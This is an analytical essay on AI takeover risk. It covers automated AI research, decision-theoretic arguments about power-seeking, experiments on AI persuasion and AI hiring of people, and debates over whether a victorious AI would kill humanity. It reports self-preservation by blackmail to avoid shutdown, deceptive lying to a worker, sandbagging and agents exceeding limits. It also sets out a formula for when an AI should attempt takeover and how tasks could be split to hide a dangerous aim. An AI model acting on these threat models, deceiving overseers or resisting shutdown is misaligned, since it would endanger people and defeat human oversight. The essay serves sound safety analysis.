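If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, ten doublings take ten years when k is 1. They take about four and a half years when k is 0.8, two years when k is 0.5, and 26 years when k is 1.2. These values are invented, but they show why specialists who agree that AI speeds up research can still disagree about whether there will be an explosion, since k could be above 1 even if AI did all of the research.

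The best evidence on the first part of the loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

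Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Davidson took the assessment as a strong reason to expect fully automated AI research sooner, but he was less sure that it pointed to an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so having more ideas could leave them waiting for machines. Speed doubled without a matching jump in computing power, so he thinks this limit can't already be severe, though it could become severe later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, in which case researchers couldn't find them with existing hardware. Davidson says it "could go either way", but expects progress to become two or three times faster even without an explosion.

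Faster research would make a takeover more likely mainly because people would have less time to study each new system. The hopeful view of testing depends on several generations of nearly human-level AI that people can study before anyone builds something much stronger. If those generations arrived weeks apart, people would have little chance to learn from them and would also rely on AI for more of the work, including the safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "diffuse sandbagging" as a possible threat. A model doing this would deliberately underperform by a little on many research tasks, and could do harm that no single task would reveal.

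### Do capable agents seek power by default?

It seems like common sense that an AI with an odd goal would want power, and philosophers have recently examined whether this is true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models the question using decision theory. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a fixed set of outcomes. At any point, it has a set of lotteries available, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and picks the branch with the highest expected value.

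We don't know what a future AI would value, so Tarsney draws its values at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of values, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others. He then asks which branch such an agent would tend to choose.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the random agent is more likely to choose the larger branch, because it can't do worse there and would do better with some values. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the larger branch with probability 1. Survival fits this definition fairly well. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so surviving only adds options. Free information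 works similarly, since an agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power fit a little less well.

These results are nearly obvious, and real choices seldom look like this, since taking one job means turning down another. Tarsney therefore looked for a way to rank any two situations by how much power they give that would also predict what a random agent does, and he proved that no such ranking exists.

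A version of his proof with ten outcomes shows why. One branch lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 3 in 12, with the other nine at 1 in 12 each. The expected values for two kinds of agent are:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome except one | 1.00 | 0.92 |
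| Content with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please will choose protection from the worst outcome over a better chance of the best one, and an agent that is hard to please will do the opposite. So we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which option gives it more power, in a sense that predicts its behaviour.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind could do better than to have absolute power, whatever it valued, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the default argument is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is much less useful when rivals keep even the strongest systems in check. The steps of the takeover argument are therefore not independent, because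 whether an AI would try to take power depends partly on whether it could succeed.

An attempt might fail, of course. Let W be the value to the AI of the situation after a successful attempt, F the value after a failed one, and S the value of carrying on as it is. It should try if the chance of failure is less than:

(W − S) ÷ (W − F)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 0.95 to an AI (W) and a failed one is worth 0 (F). If the AI's present situation is worth 0.9, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 5 percent. If its present situation is worth only 0.2, it should accept a chance of failure of up to about 79 percent. Much therefore depends on whether an AI could get most of what it wanted while people were still in charge. A system with modest aims might have little reason to rebel even if it was badly misaligned in other ways.

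Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, since companies train them and might succeed in giving them good goals or an aversion to power. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so readily that any one of them could choose the toppings, so they all have absolute power over the order at the same time. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way. His paper supports the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doesn't settle how likely developers are to build an AI with a goal that would put it in conflict with people.

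### The sceptics

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, made two main objections in July 2025. The first was that AI systems are "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes", and do nothing unless people instruct them. But the same article describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, pretended to be a person with impaired vision to get a worker to solve an online test for it. The researchers had given it the task but not told it to lie. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. A tool that works out its own methods can do damage while following instructions, and Brookings accepts that careless instructions to a superintelligence would be extremely risky.

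Its other objection was about timing. The article cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That claim is now out of date. A little over a year later, METR credited AI with most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. The surveyed researchers may still be right about scaling alone, but developers have never been limited to it.

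*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a stronger challenge because it does not depend on AI research slowing down. They expect AI to transform society the way electricity and the internet did. They distinguish the invention of a method from its spread through the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and the products people can use. A company may have a very capable model for years before hospitals, banks and armies reorganise around it.

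They also doubt that anyone would hand important decisions to a system that had not proved itself on smaller ones. In one thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. A machine that took instructions so literally would fail at ordinary errands first, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. We find this argument convincing for AI that is powerful but foolish, and less convincing for the system that MIRI describes, which understands what people want and behaves accordingly until it no longer has to.

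*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, grants that AI spreads slowly where safety matters, but disputes that this makes it a normal technology. The risk of a takeover depends on where AI has to be adopted. AI companies adopt their own models at once, without needing approval from a hospital or bank. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. Slow adoption elsewhere would still deny an AI the factories and weapons it needed, at least at first, but would do little to delay the research that might make the AI much more capable.

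### What current systems show

METR measures how much AI systems can do alone by comparing them with skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer. It found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

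AI progress has been clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a takeover would not be such a task. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, Newsroom America reports. The models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

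A 50 percent success rate is also low for a long plan. If a plan required ten tasks and a model had a 50 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. It could retry a task if failing did no harm, but a failed step in a takeover might alert people. The time horizon is good evidence that AI can do more and more without help, but it doesn't measure what AI would try to do.

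Evidence about motives is harder to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that AI agents exceeded their developers' limits often enough in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety. This behaviour shows that current methods don't reliably keep agents within bounds, but it doesn't show that any agent had a lasting aim of ruling over people. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the models learned in training to pass them.

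Anthropic nevertheless argued in its August 2026 report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that pervaded their behaviour without anyone knowing. It admitted that models might recognise when they were being tested more often than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their fairly brief review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that the company has since announced for independent evaluators, so it could test the company's reasoning much better than the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

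Anthropic's argument begins with the claim about hidden abilities. That claim is about what the models can do, whatever their goals, so it will stop being reassuring as the models improve.

METR's judgements about the risk from automated research changed within six months. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, although it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. By November it was considering the models of mid-July, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still put their catastrophic risk at low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

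## Would AI systems be able to talk people into helping, and does commerce make that likely?

An AI without robots would need people to do physical work for it, which is why the RAND team included persuasion and concealment among its four requirements. Some writers worry that the AI industry is building this ability because customers want it. We know of no standard text that sets out the whole argument. Its premises come from different writers, and joining them is our own step:

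1. Software without a body needs people to act for it in the physical world.
2. Customers pay most for AI systems that they can talk to.
3. Developers will therefore build fluent systems, whatever the risk.
4. A fluent, misaligned system could recruit people, deceive them or turn them against each other.

Fluency here means the ability to converse in ordinary language as well as a skilled human does.

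*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) supports the first premise by describing how software without a body could hire people to act for it. Someone hired through an online labour platform can drive a car, move objects and meet other people. The second premise is closest to a claim by Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, that dialogue is "critical for any practical use" of general AI. They were writing about usefulness, so the inference about what customers pay for is also ours.

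The third premise comes from *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, in which Peter, West and Riemer (2025) say they think it unwise to rely on AI companies to stop making their products more humanlike. They are worried about manipulation and loneliness, not extinction. The fourth premise comes from *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The article lists ways an AI could get people to do things: paying them, promising them wealth or power, persuading them, and blackmailing or threatening them. It also suggests that an AI could manipulate political debate through social media.

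Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a misaligned system could talk people into helping it, not that anyone will build such a system. Influencing people is also just one of seven techniques that 80,000 Hours describes, alongside hacking and making money, so an AI that was bad at persuasion could still be dangerous.

### Can machines hold a conversation?

Jobst Landgrebe, then at the German company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, considered three kinds of work for general AI. A robot that moves goods would have to understand instructions and warnings, and a machine that handles insurance claims would have to understand the documents. A system that deals with customers would have to talk about almost anything, without making them try harder than they would with a person. Because all three kinds of work require language, Landgrebe and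 Smith treated mastery of dialogue as necessary for general AI.

Landgrebe and Smith then argued that no machine could meet the condition, for three reasons. First, what somebody says next can depend on a remark made much earlier or on events outside the conversation, and no known type of mathematical model fits such a process. Second, conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough examples to train on. Third, people leave much of what they mean unspoken, so recordings don't contain it. Landgrebe and Smith expected most people to notice quickly that they were talking to a machine. The evidence at the time supported them. GPT-2, an early language model, had answered only 4.1 percent of the questions correctly in one test.

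If they had been right, the fourth premise would fail, because no AI would ever be fluent enough. Researchers have since tested their prediction on language models with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with one or two hidden partners and tries to tell human from machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person as the human 73 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

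*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. In its 36 games in Finnish, the judges ended up right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

Machines are worse at passing for human in some other settings. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI from humans with 72 percent accuracy, and the AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as the human ones. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith said no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality", and five minutes of text is much less than that. But they also expected most people to notice the machine quickly, and they were wrong about that, at least in text. And an AI doesn't have to pass for human to be persuasive, since people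 take advice from chatbots they know to be chatbots.

Their commercial prediction has also fared badly. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that answering questions and making bookings already had commercial value in 2019, but says that social chat would need a machine with general AI. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Peter and colleagues report that millions of people talk to AI companion apps every day. These numbers are good evidence that people want systems they can talk to, but weaker evidence that customers pay *most* for conversation, because user counts include people who pay nothing.

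Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their minds about general AI. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that past data can't capture, so success on old data doesn't guarantee success in new situations. They also distrust the test scores that companies publish. They cite, for example, a popular programming test that OpenAI stopped using after auditing 138 of its problems and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

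Some public leaderboards rank models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Landgrebe and Smith object that these rankings seem to measure how persuasive the answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs on long tasks with real consequences. Persuasiveness is a poor measure of intelligence, but it is the right measure of whether a model could manipulate people, so their criticism makes the fourth premise more worrying.

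### Could people reason with it?

William Rapaport thought that a shared language would make people safer. His short 2012 commentary, *Can't We Just Talk?*, replied to Itamar Arel, who had argued that conflict with a reward-driven general AI was inescapable. Arel's machine is satisfied only when things go better than it expected. It soon comes to expect any regular reward, so it always needs more.

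Rapaport answered that people also try to maximise their own well-being and have sometimes endangered humanity by doing so, but have found ways to reduce the danger. A machine with general intelligence would have to understand our language and be able to reason, so people could hope to "collaborate and negotiate with it, rather than compete with it".

This idea fits with the earlier calculation of when an AI should attempt a takeover, in which an AI content with its situation would accept only a small risk of failure. If people could learn what the AI wanted and give it most of that, they might remove its reason to rebel, but without a common language they would have to guess what it wanted.

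But besides a common language, a bargain requires each side to have something the other wants and some reason to believe the other will keep its word. People have a great deal to offer an AI while they can still switch it off, but an AI that had already taken power would have little need to trade. Some goals also rule out a deal, because no arrangement that people could survive would satisfy them.

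Trust is the harder problem, since an AI fluent enough to agree to a deal can also lie about having agreed. Rapaport wanted the machine to reason consciously as well as use language, for instance with a system that represents its knowledge explicitly, in contrast to the tacit reasoning of an artificial neural network. Today's leading chatbots are neural networks, so they have the language ability he proposed but lack the explicit reasoning that might have helped people see what they were thinking.

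So we think an AI's fluency protects people when they can independently check what it tells them and can still refuse what it asks. If they can't check, greater fluency makes the system better at deceiving them.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, the people being persuaded rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the statement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

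The human side had every encouragement. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are in points on the 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
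| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more and replied faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion also correlated more closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A dishonest AI would therefore lose little persuasiveness by inventing facts, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

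In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. These effects had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. After four and a half months, they could detect no effect on a new donation decision.

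*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 UK adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions is therefore a poor guide to what people will do.

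All these participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for twelve weeks, the first four to get used to it. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

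Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had picked the topic because it offered many openings. Even users who saw the arguments shifted by only about 0.068 standard deviations. The comparison is a little unfair to hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the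 hidden arguments were weeks old. But the effect was less than a third of the open conversation's even among users who'd had an opening within the last day.

We find this reassuring about an AI that tried to shift a whole population's opinions unnoticed, but less so about one that could choose its audience. 80,000 Hours points out that a misaligned system would most need to deceive the people with the power to shut it down. Engineers who discuss a model's work with it all day would give it far more chances to persuade them than a voter who asks for a recipe, though they would also know much more about AI and have reason to be suspicious. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade people in that position.

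### From a petition to a serious crime

Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, but helping somebody release a pathogen could mean prison or death. Most people would refuse to help if they understood what they were doing. No experiment described here tested whether AI could persuade people to do anything nearly that serious, and the real-world cases are few and ambiguous.

The best-known case is GPT-4's lie to a worker about having impaired vision. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds details that make it less dramatic than the first press reports. Researchers gave the model a budget and a helper who carried out its commands, and it turned to the worker after a researcher prompted it to do so. The model chose the lie itself, but the worker was only solving an online puzzle and had no reason to think this would hurt anyone, so the case is evidence of deception only in a small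 matter.

*Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by the US consumer group Public Citizen, describes a more serious case. According to British prosecutors, a 19-year-old who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 told a Replika chatbot about his plan. The chatbot replied "that's very wise" and offered to help. The young man brought the plan to the chatbot, so this looks more like encouragement than recruitment. That is consistent with the petition experiments, in which AI mostly moved people who were already sympathetic. We can't infer from one criminal case how often a chatbot changes what someone does.

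Open recruitment for something terrible would also have a practical problem. Suppose that a share *a* of the people an AI approaches would agree to help, and a share *r* would report it. To find *k* helpers, the AI should expect to make:

k ÷ a approaches, leading to r × k ÷ a reports

If one person in a thousand agreed to help and one in ten reported the approach, an AI would have to approach 10,000 people to recruit ten helpers, and 1,000 people would report it. These rates are invented for illustration, and an AI that knew a lot about its targets could do better. Hiding its purpose would probably work better still, because people readily accept jobs that look ordinary and would have nothing to report.

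An AI system may not need to persuade people to help, because it could pay them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people. About a third of the tasks came through channels meant for software, and the median offer was $25 per worker. Some tasks involved fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind any given task, so this does not prove that AI systems were hiring on their own initiative. Workers couldn't tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them either, because the site labelled nearly every employer as human.

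Workers on such a site see only the task description. An AI could in principle split a dangerous project into jobs that each look harmless, so that nobody involved understands the whole project. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a related problem, in which a chain of people and software makes it unclear who is responsible for a crime.

It is uncertain how far this could go. Suppliers of dangerous materials may ask questions, and a large project would need many jobs to succeed without the people involved telling each other about them. Simple checks can also help. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm, but the marketplace was not using any such checks. The rules detect suspicious descriptions, so they would be less useful against a job that looked innocent.

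### What companies gain from humanlike systems

Developers get much of a model's conversational fluency without trying for it, whereas the argument from commerce assumes they add it because it sells. Public Citizen observes that back-and-forth conversation is one more genre of writing, which a model learns from the interviews and discussion boards in its training data, just as it learns to write essays and legal briefs. A company that wanted a model only to write reports would probably get a fair conversationalist as well. The third premise could therefore be true even if the second were false.

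Companies have more choice about humanlike extras, such as a warm voice, professed feelings or stories about a life the system has never had. They could remove all of these, but according to Public Citizen, many add them because users are more likely to enjoy, trust and even bond with a chatbot that seems human. Some developers have aimed directly for long conversations. The makers of XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Landgrebe and Smith discussed in 2019, measured success by the number of turns in each session.

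Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, call the appeal of humanlike chatbots "anthropomorphic seduction". Their article, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. They argue that language models now match or beat many people at writing with apparent empathy, so advice not to treat chatbots as human will become less effective. In the University of Sydney's announcement of the article, *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), they warn of growing commercial pressure to tune models for engagement. Google DeepMind researchers have similar concerns about emotional attachment, although Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues write in *All Too Human?* that the effects of humanlike AI are often benign.

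A company that sells advertising through its chatbot has a direct interest in making the chatbot persuasive as well as likeable. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as when the search engine only displayed them.

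It is less clear whether attachment makes people easier to recruit. Users' trust in the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The hidden arguments had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Commerce may also work against persuasion, because a company that trains its model to win users' approval will tend to get one that agrees with them. An agreeable chatbot is badly suited to talking people into something they oppose. Velez and colleagues found a hint of this when a program that predicts which replies users will like scored openly persuasive replies well below subtle ones. Flattery is most dangerous when someone already has a terrible idea and wants to hear that it's wise.

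Reputation also restrains companies. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which became a public embarrassment. Much subtler persuasion can also hurt a chatbot's reputation. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the quietly persuasive chatbot found it slightly more biased than the control group found theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not measurably use it less during the experiment, so the commercial penalty may be small.

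Regulation has so far focused on honesty with customers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, Peter and colleagues note, but they doubt that disclosure will be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has warned companies not to use humanlike design to deceive consumers, but has acknowledged that many of the concerns fall outside its authority.

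Reputation and regulation give a company reasons to stop its chatbot from manipulating people, if the company finds out. Outside auditors could help by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. This should detect a slant that affects all users, but an AI that deceived only a few chosen people would be much harder to catch.

Some profitable work needs hardly any conversation. Landgrebe and Smith's examples were loan applications and insurance claims, where a machine has to read well but doesn't have to talk to anyone. A system sold for such work would still understand language and probably be fluent, but its owner could prevent it from contacting strangers or spending money. We think those limits matter more to the danger considered here than how charming the system is. They are also harder to keep, because an assistant that can send messages and make payments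 is worth more to most customers.

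## Would an AI that had taken power kill everyone?

An AI in control of human affairs could kill people slowly and by almost any means, but it would need some reason to do it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three possible reasons in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI might kill people who resist its takeover or could threaten its rule later. It might kill them as a by-product of industry, by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and materials. Or it might actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that little of the original person was left.

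An AI that killed people only to defeat resistance could easily stop short of extinction. It might not bother to find a few remote fishing villages. It might also need human allies for a while and lose them if it killed too many people. Industrial expansion has no such stopping point, because if factories made the Earth's surface uninhabitable, everyone outside a shelter would die, including islanders who would have escaped a plague. An AI that wanted to harm people might kill everyone or far fewer, depending on whom it wanted to harm.

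### An AI that does not care

The best-known argument that nobody would survive concerns an AI that is indifferent to people. Nate Soares of MIRI sets it out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, starting from Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals contain energy that an AI could burn to reach its goals a little sooner. The Sun has vastly more, but the AI could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze.

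Soares adds that the AI would have a security reason to kill people, since those who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. Another participant in the discussion below the essay disagreed, arguing that even several AI guards for every human being would take few resources compared with keeping that person fed.

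Soares responds to the objection that people are far more powerful than cows but have not wiped them out. He says that we still need cows, and that the number of horses fell steeply once we had cars. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. An AI could be fond of people in the same way, but he doesn't think developers know how to build one that is. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, he said that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

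We find this convincing for the AI that Soares describes. But he acknowledges that it doesn't show people would probably die, because it doesn't establish that a real AI would be completely indifferent.

### The price of sparing people

In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano replied that the argument should be quantified. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that set out a month later would reach slightly fewer of them.

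Greenblatt also expects a delay of probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He points out that an AI could keep people alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans, which would take fewer resources than preserving the planet.

Even the pessimists agree that the price is low. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky works out what an AI would lose by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of radius r, and sunlight at the Earth's distance d spreads over a whole sphere. In metres, the Earth's share is:

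πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

The sunlight that reaches Earth is about half a billionth of the Sun's output. That fraction is within Christiano's range, although Yudkowsky was measuring something different. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

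The disagreement is mainly about motive. Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it, because minds acquire their preferences in messy ways. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on protecting nature, helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that training on human writing might leave an AI with enough concern for people to save them from extinction if doing so took a negligible share of its resources.

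Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that people would be safe only if an AI cared about them in exactly the right way. Humans who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might similarly want to change some things about them. It might also grant people's wishes without safeguards, and somebody could then wish for the end of the world. Some of their other examples, such as people being kept in a small artificial habitat, describe disempowerment rather than extinction.

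Caring "slightly" is also ambiguous. An AI might set aside a small share of its resources for each thing it cares about, as a household might give one percent of its income to charity. A billionth of the universe would then be plenty for humanity. Or it might put each galaxy to whatever use it valued most. People would then survive only if the AI valued them more than anything else it could do with the resources needed to keep them alive, and even a billionth of everything within reach is an enormous amount to give up. Christiano's argument works only for the first kind of AI, and nobody knows which kind developers are more likely to build.

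### When slight concern is not enough

Slight concern could protect people from an AI's industry if the industry had to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare them. It would hardly protect them from an AI still fighting for power. Suppose that releasing a plague would raise an AI's chance of victory from 90 to 91 percent. To spare people, the AI would then have to give up about one percent of everything it hoped to win, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Only an AI with human survival among its main aims would be likely to accept that loss. Slight concern would also do little to restrain an AI that had a stronger wish to harm people.

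The danger from fighting during a takeover depends on how powerful the AI is. Christiano expects weaker systems to kill more people, because they might have to carry out threats or might have no other way to make themselves safe. A very powerful AI could protect itself from humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, and that earlier failed attempts could also kill many.

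If AI systems went to war with each other, their industry could make the climate deadly for humans. AI systems as a group would lose almost nothing by building their factories a few days later to protect the climate. But in a war, a system that built its factories a few days sooner than its enemy might win a much larger share of all resources, so protecting the climate could put either side at too great a disadvantage. Christiano considered this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly get so far ahead that nobody could compete with it.

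Greenblatt describes two other reasons why an AI with slight concern for people might not save them. An AI in a great hurry might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, though he notes that such an AI would also usually have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, just as human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

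### Would people be worth keeping?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still find them useful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. It wants zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it.

If governments can still punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys zinc rather than stealing it. But an AI that had taken power would be too strong to punish, so Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, looks for other reasons it might hold back.

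Competition between AI systems is one possible protection for people. If several equally strong AI systems each controlled a territory, people could leave a ruler that took too much and work for a rival. Each AI would then have a reason to take less so that they stayed. This protection fails if people can't move, if the AI systems collude, or if an AI cares too little about its future income.

A single AI with no rivals could still have a long-term stake in what people produce, like a king who taxes his peasants instead of robbing them. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later year if it has done so. Let T be what it could collect in tax every year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. It chooses to tax if:

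δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

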